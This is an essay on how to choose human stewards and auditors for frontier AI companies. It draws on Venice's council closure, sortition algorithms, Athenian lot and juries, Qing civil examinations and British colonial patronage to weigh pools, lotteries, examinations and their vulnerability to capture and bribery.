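Venice's leading families openly restricted, by statute, who could join the Great Council, which supplied both the electors and the candidates for doge. In the late thirteenth century, new merchant families were entering the council quickly. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) traced its membership through the surviving lists and found that 47 of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s had none by the mid-1290s, when 50 new families held 13% of the seats.

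Four motions to secure permanent control for the established families failed between 1286 and 1296. The motion that passed on 28 February 1297 let the Council of Forty, a smaller body controlled by older families, decide who could sit in the Great Council. Anyone who had sat there during the previous four years kept his place if 12 of the Forty supported him, while outsiders faced much higher obstacles. A year later the Forty became closed to families with less than two generations in the Great Council, so newcomers could not take over the body that decided eligibility. By 1323 a man could sit in the Great Council only if his father and grandfather had. The rate at which families dropped out of the council fell from 1.2% a year before the closure to 0.14% after it.

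The closure seems to have had a large effect on who became doge. Mowbray and Gollmann count 206 families in Venice's ruling class at the closure and 532 that sat in the council at some point between then and 1797. Those 206 families produced all but five of the doges elected under the rules of 1268, although more than a fifth of the families had died out by 1400. The lots and votes could not select anyone from outside the ruling class.

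The closure does not fully explain this. In the 1260s, when the council was still open, 21 families already held half of its seats, and old families would probably have supplied most of the doges even without the closure. Families that joined centuries later also had fewer elections to compete in.

Venice's old families protected themselves by shutting newcomers out. The Medici protected themselves by choosing which newcomers to let in, so a rule that only requires the pool of eligible people to be large, or to include newcomers, would not have stopped them.

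### How citizens' assemblies build a pool

Modern citizens' assemblies choose their members without a scrutiny. These assemblies are panels of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who study a public question and recommend what to do. The organisers write to a random sample of the population, so candidates don't need a commission's approval. According to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run such assemblies.

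But people can refuse, and often only a few in every hundred accept. Those who accept tend to be more educated and more interested in the subject than those who refuse, so the pool is skewed even if nobody has manipulated it. Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places (Procaccia, 2025, *Sortition*). To make the panel resemble the country, the organisers used quotas for gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change.

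Quotas correct the skew by giving people unequal chances of selection, which *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains is mathematically unavoidable when the pool is skewed. For example, if organisers need 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates from a pool of 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates, a graduate has a 5.6% chance of selection and a non-graduate has a 50% chance.

The problem gets much harder with seven overlapping traits, and no known method finds a valid panel quickly in every case. Organisers have often used a "greedy" procedure. For each trait, a computer divides the number of places still to fill by the number of remaining volunteers who have it. The computer picks someone at random from the group with the highest ratio, then recalculates, starting again if the quotas can no longer be met. This usually produces a panel, but some volunteers have almost no chance of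 joining it. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that these volunteers may share a combination of traits. For example, a panel can meet separate quotas for women and for young people without including any young women.

Bailey Flanigan, Ariel Procaccia and three colleagues published a fairer method in *Nature* in 2021. It draws one complete panel from a set of panels that all satisfy the quotas, rather than picking people one at a time. It sets each panel's odds so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. Organisers in the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere have used software for this method.

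Quotas also reward lying. In the invented pool, a graduate who claims not to have a degree raises her chance of selection from 5.6% to almost 50%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports organisers' anecdotes about volunteers who falsely claimed under-represented traits that are hard to check. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) shows that under two leading algorithms, as the pool grows, lying can raise a volunteer's chance from almost zero to near certainty. Roughly speaking, this happens because a volunteer who claims a combination of traits that the quotas need and hardly anyone else has becomes indispensable.

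The proposed remedy is to make the choice as random as the quotas permit. Drawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas would achieve this but take too long, so the new algorithm reaches the same result by a shortcut. It makes lying less effective, but it gives up some of the equality between volunteers that the 2021 method was designed to achieve.

People still have to choose which traits get a quota. Climate Assembly UK included concern about climate change. If its organisers had left that out, even a fair draw could have produced a panel of climate enthusiasts.

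### Experts or citizens for AI bodies

Anthropic's trustees can apparently appoint anyone they like after notifying the company, so in practice they choose from people they know or hear about. A body that wanted a more formal pool of candidates would have to choose between a short list of experts and a long list of mostly non-experts.

A small pool of eligible people is easy for a developer to fill with allies. Few experts on frontier models lack industry ties to begin with, and a developer can create more ties by hiring people, funding research or lending its name to a fellowship, all of which it may do for good reasons. In a pool of a few dozen, a handful of such people can matter a great deal, as the arithmetic at the start of this section suggests. If expertise is defined as experience training large models, nearly everyone eligible will come from industry. A definition that includes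 computer security, statistics or the regulation of dangerous technologies brings in people with less to gain from any one developer.

The case for a long list of eligible people rests partly on distrust of experts. Gordon Gibson, who designed British Columbia's 2004 citizens' assembly on its voting system, complained that experts and special interests had "almost captured" ordinary politics (quoted in Sintomer). He wanted randomly chosen citizens to bring the public interest back in. But his assembly had nearly 12 months to study a single question. Stewards of an AI company may have to decide within days whether a safety test was good enough. People who can't judge that for themselves will depend on whoever briefs them, so the company would want to control the briefing instead of the list.

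Quotas would help a panel of five less than they help an assembly of 110. Some balancing is still worthwhile, because a plain draw of five people from a population split evenly between graduates and non-graduates will produce a group of only graduates or only non-graduates one time in 16. But five seats can't reflect seven traits. Quotas based on what candidates say about themselves, such as how worried they are about AI, would also invite the lying that assembly organisers already report. Past employment and shareholdings are much easier to check.

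The most defensible pool for a body that decides on releases seems to be several hundred to a few thousand people with broadly relevant knowledge, perhaps admitted by examination. A broad pool of citizens suits questions that can be decided more slowly, such as what risks the public is willing to accept.

The company shouldn't keep the list of eligible candidates. Florence's experience counts against letting the sitting stewards keep it, since office-holders there sat on the commission that decided who could succeed them. A government department is more independent of the company, but it may have its own quarrels or contracts with AI developers. Universities and professional societies take industry money. No keeper is neutral enough to be given free discretion, so it makes more sense to limit what any keeper can do.

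The safest lists are those compiled for another purpose, such as the electoral register from which courts draw jurors. For experts, the nearest equivalent would be a published rule that anyone could check, such as a certain qualification plus a number of years in one of several fields. Where judgement is unavoidable, several unconnected bodies could each add a limited number of names, but none could remove another's. Any removal would need a stated reason, and approvals would last through at least one later revision of the list, as they did in Florence before the Medici replaced the bags of names. Revisions should happen on fixed dates, because Florentine governments could postpone a scrutiny when the existing bags suited them.

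Florence's bans would also work well for choosing AI stewards. An expert who holds shares in a developer or has recently worked for one could stay on the list and stand aside if drawn, so the pool would not permanently lose her knowledge over a temporary conflict. The keeper of the list should publish how many people on it are currently free to serve, because a long list offers little choice if most of them are ineligible. Florence needed more than three draws for every seat it filled. If conflicts of interest are about as common among AI experts, only about a dozen people on a list of 40 would be free to serve.

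## Drawing stewards by lot

The simplest way to choose stewards from a pool of candidates is to draw names. Athens filled most of its civilian offices this way in the fourth century BC. By then, the Athenians had learned that drawing names too early gives little protection against corruption.

### Which offices Athens filled by lot

Athens drew lots for nearly all its routine officials, according to the fullest ancient description of the system, a treatise on the Athenian constitution from Aristotle's school. These officials included the ten treasurers who looked after the gold and money of the goddess Athena. An old law reserved that post for the richest class, but in practice a poor man could hold it if he was drawn. The city also drew lots for the Council of 500, taking fifty men from each of the ten tribes into which it divided its citizens. The Council had to consider every proposal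 before the citizens' Assembly could vote on it. One councillor, also drawn by lot, kept the keys to the state's money and records for one night and day, and could never do so again.

These jobs mostly needed honesty and care, and the city limited the damage any one holder could do. The treasurers worked as a board and took over the valuables in front of the Council. Athens also vetted officials before they took office and audited them afterwards.

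The Assembly elected all ten generals by open vote rather than by lot, and they could serve any number of times, whereas a citizen could hold most other posts only once. Athens also elected the officials in charge of military funds, the festival fund and the water supply. The treatise gives no reason, but presumably experience mattered in these jobs and a bad year could be disastrous. Voting did not guarantee experience, however. According to the treatise, Athenians in the mid-fifth century chose generals for their family's standing, and expeditions repeatedly lost two or three thousand men.

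Selection by lot did not guarantee honesty either. Athens once divided some of these posts among its demes, the villages and city districts that made up each tribe, and the demes sold them. The city responded by drawing lots across whole tribes for most of those posts, so a buyer had to deal with many more people.

### The jury that Anytus bribed

Athens chose 6,000 potential jurors by lot each year. For much of the fifth century it seems to have assigned them to particular courts for long periods, so a defendant could find out who was likely to try him. The general Anytus faced trial after Athens lost Pylos, its stronghold in Spartan territory. The Aristotelian *Constitution of the Athenians* reports that he bribed the jury and escaped conviction, and names him as the first person to do so. His jurors had been chosen by lot, but the lottery took place before his trial, so he could probably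 find out whom to bribe.

From about 409 BC, around the time of that trial, Athens assigned groups of jurors to courts by lot early on the morning of each trial. Each group had a letter, and a comedy of 388 BC mentions people who had got hold of several letters, presumably to improve their chances of a day's pay. Athens later drew jurors one by one.

By the time of the treatise, would-be jurors arrived in the morning with wooden name tickets, and a draw decided which of them would serve. Each man selected then drew a token to determine his court. Another draw assigned the presiding magistrates to courts. Most courts had 500 jurors, and the most important cases had 1,500. Jurors voted in secret, using bronze ballots that looked alike when a juror covered the stem with his fingers.

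The treatise doesn't link the morning draw to Anytus, so the case for a connection rests on timing and on how well the remedy fits the offence. *Life Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* concludes that the lot, the size of the juries and the random assignment of cases together "precluded bribery or corruption". That is probably too strong, since a bribe that worked and stayed secret would have left no record. But bribing a jury must have become much harder when nobody knew who would be on it until the day of the trial.

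### What a draw costs a briber

Suppose a board of five decides by majority and everybody knows who its members are. Three bribes are enough to control it. Now suppose that an official draws the five from a pool of 500 after the briber has paid. If he has bought a share *p* of the pool, his chance of getting at least three of the five is roughly

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

A briber who bribes 50 people, a tenth of the pool, has less than a 1% chance of getting a majority. If he bribes half the pool, he has an even chance. For a 90% chance, he needs to bribe 377 people, about three quarters of the pool, which is more than 120 times as many bribes as before.

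A more careful briber would promise money only to people who are drawn and then vote his way. He would then pay at most five people, but he would still have to make the offer to 377, so the risk of exposure could deter him even if the expense did not. If each person he approaches has a 1% chance of reporting him, he has about a 2% chance of avoiding a report, compared with 97% when the board is known and he approaches only three people.

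All of this depends on the briber having to act before the draw. If he can wait until the names are out, he again needs to pay only three bribes. In Athens he had at most a few hours to reach the people drawn. A steward drawn for a one-year term would be a known target all year, and the lottery would not protect her from a bribe or job offer made after the draw. This is a strong reason to draw people for one decision at a time.

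Drawing lots also lets a minority win control by luck. A bloc with 20% of the pool would lose any majority vote against a united opposition, but if officials redraw a five-person panel every year for ten years, the bloc has a 45% chance of controlling it at least once. Larger panels make this much less likely, as the following table shows. The table assumes a large pool and a bloc whose members always vote together.

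| Panel size | Bloc has 20% of the pool | Bloc has 40% | Bloc has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 32% | 68% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 27% | 73% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 21% | 79% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 15% | 85% |

A bloc that makes up 20% of the pool wins a majority on a panel of 25 about once in 2,700 draws, and practically never on a jury of 500. A bloc of 40% is harder to shut out. Enlarging the panel protects against an unlucky draw, but it helps a bloc that already has most of the pool. It therefore makes bribery slightly easier for someone rich enough to buy most of the pool, who needs only a little over 60% of it for a 90% chance of a majority on a panel of 25.

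### Bagg's case for narrow tasks

The arithmetic doesn't show whether people drawn by lot can do the job. Bagg thinks that depends mainly on how open-ended the job is. He argues that legislating is the wrong task for them, though many supporters of sortition want a randomly chosen legislature because they expect it to look and think like the public. Laws interact with one another and compete for the same money, so even very able citizens would need years of training before they could form independent opinions about all of them. Until then, they would depend on whoever taught them and set the agenda. The training staff would become extremely powerful, and interest groups would try to capture the staff instead of the legislators.

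His alternative is what he calls a citizen oversight jury. It would sit for a few days or weeks and decide one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials who approved a merger or a defence contract had favoured a private interest at the public's expense. Service would be compulsory, which avoids the skew of relying on volunteers. As in a trial, each side would have an advocate, and the law would fix the standard of proof in advance. Challengers to a defence contract might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winner had manipulated officials, while challengers to a merger might only have to show harm to the public. The jury could be allowed to cancel a decision, or only to send it for further review.

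Advocates matter because they make the jurors less dependent on supposedly neutral staff. The jurors know that both sides are partisan and can compare them. The narrow question also helps, because recognising a violation of the public interest is often easier than saying what the public interest requires. In Bagg's example of an auction of broadcasting rights, people may have no idea which auction design would raise the most money for the state but can still be sure that a telecoms company should not bribe the auctioneer.

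He considers several objections. A legislature might bias the design of the juries, but it could do that to any oversight body. Anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial already protect ordinary jurors from bribes and threats, and could protect these jurors too. He also thinks critics exaggerate how badly jurors handle expert evidence. The objection he takes most seriously is that another body with a veto makes change harder, even good change. In frontier AI, a jury that could only stop releases would favour delay. Whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous one thinks the next model is, and on whether a competitor would release something similar anyway.

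### Power without accountability

In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, the political theorists Landa and Pevnick (2020) accept for the sake of argument that the draw is fair and the people drawn are competent. They argue that an elected politician who sells favours risks losing the next election, but someone drawn by lot will leave office whatever she does. She has much influence over the outcome and answers to nobody, a combination they call "outright dangerous". To influence members, a trade group needs only a reputation for finding former members good jobs. Later members will never have such an opportunity again, so they have a strong incentive to take it.

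They doubt that the obvious remedies would work. Civic duty will restrain some people, but not enough. Harsh penalties for misconduct would deter cautious people from serving, leaving a panel of risk-takers and people who enjoy attention. Compulsory service would solve that problem, but they consider it too great an intrusion on personal freedom. Choosing a panel that resembles the public doesn't help either, because once its members have power to sell, they have an interest that the public does not share.

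Designers also face a dilemma over how long members serve. Members with short terms know little and rely on officials, who can delay until the next group arrives. Long terms let members learn the job, but also give lobbyists time to get to know them. How much power to give a panel is a similar problem, since any panel strong enough to change much is also worth capturing. Landa and Pevnick would therefore use randomly chosen panels to inform public debate, and would want the public to treat the panels' conclusions as useful but nonbinding evidence.

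Much of this is an argument against legislatures chosen by lot, and Bagg largely agrees with it. It also compares lotteries with elections, but the public doesn't elect AI stewards as it elects a parliament. Replacing Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation directors with stewards drawn by lot would remove little accountability to the public, because the current trustees and directors have hardly any. Compulsory service is also easier to defend for a week than for several years, and many countries already require it of jurors.

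The objection that companies could reward stewards with future jobs is harder to answer. Bagg says that ordinary citizens don't have the career ambitions that make officials vulnerable, while Landa and Pevnick say that a one-off opportunity makes people more willing to sell their decisions. Who is right may depend on the pool stewards are drawn from. People would notice if a nurse sat on a jury that cleared an AI company and then took a highly paid job there, but the same step by a machine-learning researcher would look like an ordinary career move. Drawing by lot therefore protects against this kind of reward much better with a pool of citizens than with a pool of experts, who are the people most AI bodies would want. Secret ballots would help with both pools, although a company could still reward everyone on a small panel that gave it what it wanted.

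There is little evidence to settle the dispute. No modern state has a legislature chosen by lot, and Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that their comparison is mostly theoretical. They also warn against relying on the good behaviour of existing citizens' panels as evidence, because little depended on those panels' decisions. A panel that could delay a major AI release would face far more pressure.

### Does winning by lot change how people behave?

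Rulers can be corrupt without anyone bribing them. In *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, Conover cites Aristotle's view that a state becomes corrupt when its rulers govern in their own interest. Some researchers think the selection method directly affects whether rulers do this, because people who win a contest come to believe they deserve whatever they can take, whereas those chosen by lot know they were lucky.

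Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested the idea on 864 students in Zurich. They divided the students into 144 groups of six and gave everyone 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In a third of the groups, the best scorer became leader. In another third, a lottery chose the leader from all six members, and in the rest, from the three best scorers. The last method imitated a rule that the University of Basel adopted in 1718, after powerful families had corrupted the appointment of professors. Under that rule, the professors narrowed the qualified candidates to three, and a lottery decided among them.

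Each leader then divided real money between herself and her five followers. She could give everyone 210 units, worth about $23, or take slightly more than the others. She could also choose one of two selfish splits, which shrank the total. In the more extreme one, she kept 370 units and left each follower 10. The researchers classed leaders as overconfident if they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

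| How the group got its leader | Leaders' average score out of 30 | Selfish splits, all leaders | Selfish splits, overconfident leaders | Selfish splits, other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer | 15.5 | 15 of 48 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 |
| Lottery among all six | 11.8 | 14 of 48 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 |
| Lottery among the top three | 12.1 | 13 of 48 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the overconfident leaders. Using a statistical model, they estimate that a markedly overconfident leader would choose a selfish split 42% of the time after winning the contest, 32% after a pure lottery and 10% after a lottery among the top three. The difference between 42% and 10% is statistically significant, but the difference between 42% and 32% is not. In a follow-up experiment, very few of 168 other people considered the selfish splits appropriate under any of the methods, so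 the contest winners were not simply taking what others thought they had earned.

For leaders as a whole, however, drawing from the top three made almost no difference, because it seems to have made overconfident leaders more generous and the others more selfish. The researchers mention the increased selfishness in a footnote and leave it for future work, since their definition of hubris covers only overconfident people. Someone designing a selection process would have to consider both groups. The method would still be valuable if overconfident people are especially likely to seek power, which is plausible but was not tested in the experiment.

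The lottery also selected less competent leaders. Leaders drawn from the top three answered 3.4 fewer questions correctly than leaders who had won the contest, and did hardly better than those from the pure lottery. The small gap between the two lotteries was partly due to chance, because the pure lottery happened to pick better-than-average members of its groups. The researchers also offer a mathematical model in which a well-designed mixture of contest and lottery always beats a contest alone. But the model assumes that the lottery completely removes the temptation that winning a contest creates, so it mostly restates the theory they wanted to test.

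*Mit Losglück zum Manager* (Rost, Osterloh and colleagues, 2021), an article in a German management magazine, goes further and recommends lotteries for choosing chief executives and supervisory board members, rejecting the worry that this would put lucky fools in charge. The experiment is weak support for such a large step, because its leaders were students who made one decision over a few dollars, and nobody was trying to bribe them. It is better evidence that selection methods can affect behaviour than that any particular method would make AI stewards more honest.

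### Which AI tasks suit a lottery

Assigning auditors may be the best use of a lottery in overseeing frontier AI. A public body could keep a list of qualified firms and draw one shortly before each audit, much as Athens drew magistrates for its courts. The White House Accord instead lets each company hire its own auditor. Every firm on the list would be qualified, so choosing by lot would sacrifice little competence. The main difficulty is that there may be few such firms, and any of them might hope to sell the company other services later.

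Panels chosen by lot could also decide whether a company had followed its published safety policy. This is close to the kind of question Bagg has in mind, because it has a written standard and a yes-or-no answer. The panels would need to hear from a capable advocate opposing the company, with enough money and access to the model to challenge the company's account of its tests.

Decisions about releasing a model are a harder case because they combine two questions. The first is whether the test results fall within limits set beforehand, which a panel drawn from people with relevant technical knowledge could check in a few days. The second is whether the limits fail to cover something. Judging that, as OpenAI's safety committee may have to, takes people who have followed these systems for years. Such people are more like Athenian generals than jurors, so choosing them purely by lot would be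 unwise.

The same is true of trustees who elect a company's directors. They need judgement about people as well as technology, and they serve long enough for anyone who wants to influence them to approach them after the draw. A lottery among three well-qualified finalists would still be worth considering. It would cut a favoured candidate's chance of getting the seat to one in three, provided that the sitting trustees had not also chosen friends as the other two finalists.

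Members of short-notice panels would have to see confidential test results and perhaps details of dangerous capabilities, a practical problem that Athens did not face. Background checks can take months, so officials would have to complete them for the whole pool before any draw. A briber might then learn who was in the pool, but if it contained 500 people, he would still have to approach hundreds of them.

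## Testing candidates by examination

A lottery gives the least able person in the pool the same chance as the most able, so someone has to decide beforehand who is able enough to enter. Imperial China used written examinations to decide who was fit for office. Success brought rank and legal privileges, so people tried to cheat at every stage, and much of the procedure developed in response to particular frauds.

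Under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), there were three levels of examination. Prefectures held the lowest twice every three years, and those who passed joined the gentry and were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment. Passing the provincial examination, held every three years, made men eligible for junior office. Senior office required passing the national examination in Beijing, which ended with a test in the palace. *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion* (Elman, 2014) reports that by 1850 some 4.5 million men were competing at the local level and 150,000 went on to the provincial examination. According to figures in *History of Education and Literacy in China*, about one in 100 candidates passed the provincial examination, and one in 30 of those passed the national one.

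### From the gate to the pass list

Guards searched candidates at the gate because many tried to smuggle in texts. Facts and Details' *Chinese Imperial Examination System* quotes the sinologist Derk Bodde's description of the thousands of small brick cells inside, arranged in straight rows, each with a bench and a table. The cells and the officials watching them made it harder to copy from a neighbour or swap papers.

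Searching candidates could not reveal that one was an impostor. In 1825 Li Yinquan, who had already passed the provincial examination, agreed to sit it again for someone else. According to Academia Sinica's *Communication from Ministry of Rites on the Unsuccessful Imposture*, he would receive 1,800 taels (a tael was a little over an ounce of silver) if the candidate passed and 200 if he failed. The authorities caught him and had him flogged.

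Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), a new rule required clerks to cover the names on examination papers to stop examiners favouring families they knew. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares prefectures with and without prominent elite families, before and after the reforms that introduced this rule. Where such families lived, commoners' share of the successful candidates rose, and commoners also caught up somewhat with the elite in scholarship and political careers. The reforms also ended local officials' freedom to recommend candidates, so covering the names may explain only part of these gains.

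An examiner could still recognise a friend's handwriting, so clerks recopied every paper in red ink and the examiners marked the copy. This involved more officials, who made mistakes. A review of the provincial examinations of 1855 found omissions in the red copies and too many corrections in the black originals. Academia Sinica's *Communication from Ministry of Personnel on the Administered Punishments of Officials* records that the examiners lost between three and twelve months' pay and that successful candidates had to miss the next national examination. Wang's *Whispers from the hall of secrets* (2025) reports that nobody recopied papers in the palace examination, which candidates wrote directly for the emperor. Recopying protected the emperor from his officials' favouritism, so he presumably saw no need for it when candidates wrote for him.

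Several examiners shared the marking, so bribing one of them was less useful. In the provinces, associate examiners read the papers first and recommended the best to their seniors. The state also locked the examiners in, much as the Church locks in cardinals, to keep letters and bribes from reaching them. The provincial governor, who supervised the examination, was locked in too. In 1893 the governor of Zhejiang had to leave others to investigate an attempt to bribe the chief examiner because he was about to enter the compound.

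Regional quotas were a response to suspected cheating more than to proven fraud. In 1397 only southerners passed the national examination. Northern candidates protested, and then accused the officials who reviewed the papers of colluding with the examiners. The World of Chinese's *Three Famous Chinese Imperial Examination Cheats* recounts that the emperor exiled the main examiner, executed a leading reviewer and issued a new list of 61 men, all from the north. It remains unclear whether anyone had cheated, because the south was richer and its candidates generally did better. Elman's *Examination Systems, China* reports that officials reserved 40% of the highest degrees for the north from 1425, and a year later changed the split to 55% for the south, 35% for the north and 10% for a new central region.

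### Slips, code words and the scandal of 1858

Covering names and recopying papers conceal a writer's identity only if the writer wants it concealed. A candidate can agree on a phrase with an examiner beforehand and put it in his essay, and an accurate copyist will reproduce it.

*Justice for All* (Buck 1993) describes one such attempt. In 1893 Zhou Fuqing, an official on leave to mourn his stepmother, learned that a man who had graduated with him was to be chief examiner in Zhejiang. Zhou intercepted the examiner's boat on its way and sent a servant aboard with a letter. It contained a promissory note for 10,000 taels, the names of his son and another candidate, the surnames of four more families, and a four-character code for recognising the papers. Like the Athenian general Anytus, Zhou knew whom to bribe well before the decision, and the examiner had not yet been locked in for the examination.

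The examiner had the servant arrested. Zhou's grandson later published a version in which the examiner first put the letter aside unopened because a colleague was on board, and the servant then shouted that there was money inside and demanded a receipt. If that is true, the plan came to light by chance, and the examiner might otherwise have taken the money.

The largest scandal of the period began in 1858 in Shuntian, the prefecture that included Beijing. Investigators heard that the chief examiner, Bojun, had passed one candidate at another's expense, and they inspected more than fifty papers. They found that the son of another examiner, Cheng Tinggui, had collected slips of paper from the sons of the president of the Board of War and other senior officials, and had sent a servant into the locked compound with them. Such slips had holes cut in them, and when an examiner laid one over the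 right paper, the characters that showed through identified the candidate. Cheng passed none of these candidates, but he concealed what his son had done. The emperor ruled that the secret communication was itself a capital crime.

By Buck's count, the investigations led to five death sentences and nine military exiles. Two people died in custody, and as many as ninety others lost pay, rank or office. Bojun was the most senior official the Qing executed over an examination, according to Gabbiani (2016), in *Corruption and its Enemies*. Some contemporaries thought he was the victim of a conspiracy, and Gabbiani finds the affair closely tied to the politics of the time. The number of punishments is therefore a poor measure of how much cheating there was.

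The executions also did not make later officials eager to enforce the law. After 1858, collusion carried the death penalty even if the candidate failed. When Zhou was caught, the governor claimed he could not find the four families, and the central Board of Punishments argued for flogging and exile. The emperor imposed a death sentence subject to annual review, but nobody carried it out, and Zhou left prison after seven years. Buck suggests that the law's severity may have encouraged officials to look for a way around it.

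Nobody knows how common cheating was, and the two estimates here are guesses. The reformer Feng Guifen, whom Buck quotes, thought that seven or eight men in ten engaged in malpractice and that the state punished one case every few years. "Everyone knows it except the Emperor," he wrote. A foreign writer, in a Victorian magazine article at Dickens Journals Online, reported a common belief that one in twelve places was given as a favour, usually for a large payment.

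Even retesting could not settle who had cheated. After rumours of corruption in Jiangnan's 1657 examination, the emperor made all 112 successful candidates sit again while he watched. Fourteen failed, and eight more failed another test the following year, according to Academia Sinica's *Administrative Punishments for the Case of Malpractice in the Jiangnan Provincial Examination*. The state executed the two senior examiners and seventeen assistants. Some of the 22 candidates who failed may have bought their places, but others may have performed poorly that day in a very hard examination.

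### Purchase, wealth and the set essay

Bai and Jia (2015) report in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* that the Qing emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province in 1781 for selling degrees. But in the dynasty's last decades, the government increasingly sold lower degrees itself to raise money. It also sold posts. Zhou had passed every level of the examinations and still bought his last position in Beijing. Broadstreet's *The Myth of Meritocracy*, which draws on data about every known Qing prefect, concludes that examinations were one of several routes to office and not the main one. Designers who secure one route to AI stewardship should also check how many people get in by other routes.

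Wealthy families had a large advantage without breaking any rule. The examinations used a classical language that nobody spoke, and there were no public schools to teach it, so families had to pay tutors for years. The rules barred women altogether. Historians still disagree about how far the system helped ordinary men to rise, but it at least made inherited power less secure. *‘A truly remarkable phenomenon’*, in the South China Morning Post, describes a study of the Tang dynasty (618–907) which found that sons and grandsons of high officials often failed, so no family could monopolise office.

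Under the Ming and Qing, candidates wrote "eight-legged essays" on Confucian texts for which the state prescribed an interpretation. The essays' fixed sections let examiners compare thousands of papers quickly, but the form rewarded candidates for reproducing an orthodoxy. Elman cautions that the examiners were too tired and rushed to enforce that orthodoxy consistently, and he calls the final rankings haphazard. Xue Yunsheng, a president of the Board of Punishments, complained in his commentary on the law that candidates did not study what they would need in office.

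Passing the examinations also created new loyalties between candidates and examiners. *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* (Bai and Jia, 2026) tracks 24,269 men who took part in 112 national examinations under the Qing. Those who performed well were more likely to reach high office, as were those with ties to powerful examiners, and the two advantages reinforced each other. Even when anonymous marking stops an examiner from choosing a protégé, he can still acquire one once the names are known.

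### Unrest after abolition

The government abolished the examinations in 1905, and revolution ended the dynasty six years later. Bai and Jia (2016) used the quotas for the entry-level examination to test whether the two events were connected. These quotas had hardly changed for centuries, so some of the 262 prefectures in the study offered far more places per person than others. If abolition turned people towards revolution, the effect should have been strongest in the prefectures that lost the most places per person.

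The 2015 version of the study traces the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary organizations between 1900 and 1906. After abolition, a prefecture whose quota per person was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) became 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce revolutionaries, an increase equal to about half the average probability. It was also about five points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, a third of the average. High-quota prefectures had shown no such trend before September 1905, and they were no more likely to join the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, which had nothing to do with examinations.

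Bai and Jia think the most likely reason is that abolition took away commoners' hope of joining the elite. This is good evidence that the examinations helped keep the peace, but we can learn little from it about whether they were honest, because people would keep investing in a corrupt examination if they believed they had a reasonable chance. The evidence also doesn't prove that the examinations chose better officials than the system that replaced them.

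*The Making of Bad Gentry* comes closer to measuring honesty by linking the abolition of China's imperial examinations to protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911. If the hope of a higher degree had restrained the gentry, losing that hope could have made them behave worse. But protests measure misconduct only indirectly, and people had many other reasons to protest in those years.

### Patronage in the British colonial service

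Better evidence on performance comes from the British colonial service, which never examined its senior appointees. Until 1930 the minister for the colonies could appoint governors as he pleased. A reform that year put the appointments under an independent board. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) used records of 456 governors in 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966 to measure how much the minister's discretion had harmed performance.

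Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers changed about every three years, while governors served for six, so the same governor was often connected in some years and unconnected in others. Xu could therefore compare each governor's connected years with his unconnected ones, which rules out the explanation that well-connected men were less able.

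Before 1930, governors earned 10% more when they were connected, because they got better colonies. In the same post, a connected governor raised 4% less revenue a year, mainly because he granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite. Both gaps disappeared after the reform, as Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* summarises.

The comparison across 1930 is less reliable than the comparison within careers, since the Depression and much else changed the empire at about the same time. Revenue is also an incomplete measure of good government, particularly in a colony, and an exemption for settlers might reflect favouritism, laziness or a sincere policy. The results still suggest that it is risky to ignore who controls a steward's next appointment. Governors behaved differently once a friend became minister, though their abilities had not changed. An entrance examination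 would not have prevented this, but an independent board might have, even if it set no examination.

### What a test could tell us about an AI steward

Candidates would need to pass some test of knowledge to enter a pool of several hundred people qualified to judge a release. The most useful test would probably imitate the work. Candidates could receive an invented risk report with planted faults. For example, the company might have tested an earlier version of the model, or changed its safety threshold after seeing the results. Candidates would have to find the faults, explain which ones mattered and say what they would ask the company. Before relying on the test, its designers could try it on people known to be good or bad at this work and drop any question that fails to tell them apart.

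Two markers could grade each anonymous paper separately, with a third to settle large disagreements. A pass mark followed by a lottery seems better than a ranking, because small differences in marks are mostly noise and a ranking encourages candidates to spend months on coaching that adds little to their judgement. AI developers could pay for such coaching, as wealthy Chinese families paid for tutors. Their current and former employees would also start with an advantage, so the pool might need a cap on people with ties to any one company, as China capped the number of southern candidates who could pass.

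No written test can establish whether someone will stay independent under pressure. A candidate asked what she would do if a chief executive threatened her position knows which answer will pass. The Chinese examinations tested knowledge of moral philosophy for centuries, and Zhou Fuqing passed all of them before he wrote his letter. Independence may also depend on circumstances, since the behaviour of Xu's governors varied partly with who held power over them. A candidate's record is better evidence than an essay. She may have published findings that displeased an employer, or given up a well-paid job over a disagreement. Such a record can still mislead, because some people clash with employers out of temperament rather than principle.

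### Who would set the questions

Elman (2013) emphasises in *The Civil Examination System in Late Imperial China, 1400–1900* that the throne had final authority over selection. A developer that wrote the test for its own overseers would have similar power. It could define competence as familiarity with its own safety methods, and so exclude the people most likely to criticise them. An organisation that campaigns against AI development could bias the test in the opposite direction by treating a high estimate of catastrophic risk as a correct answer.

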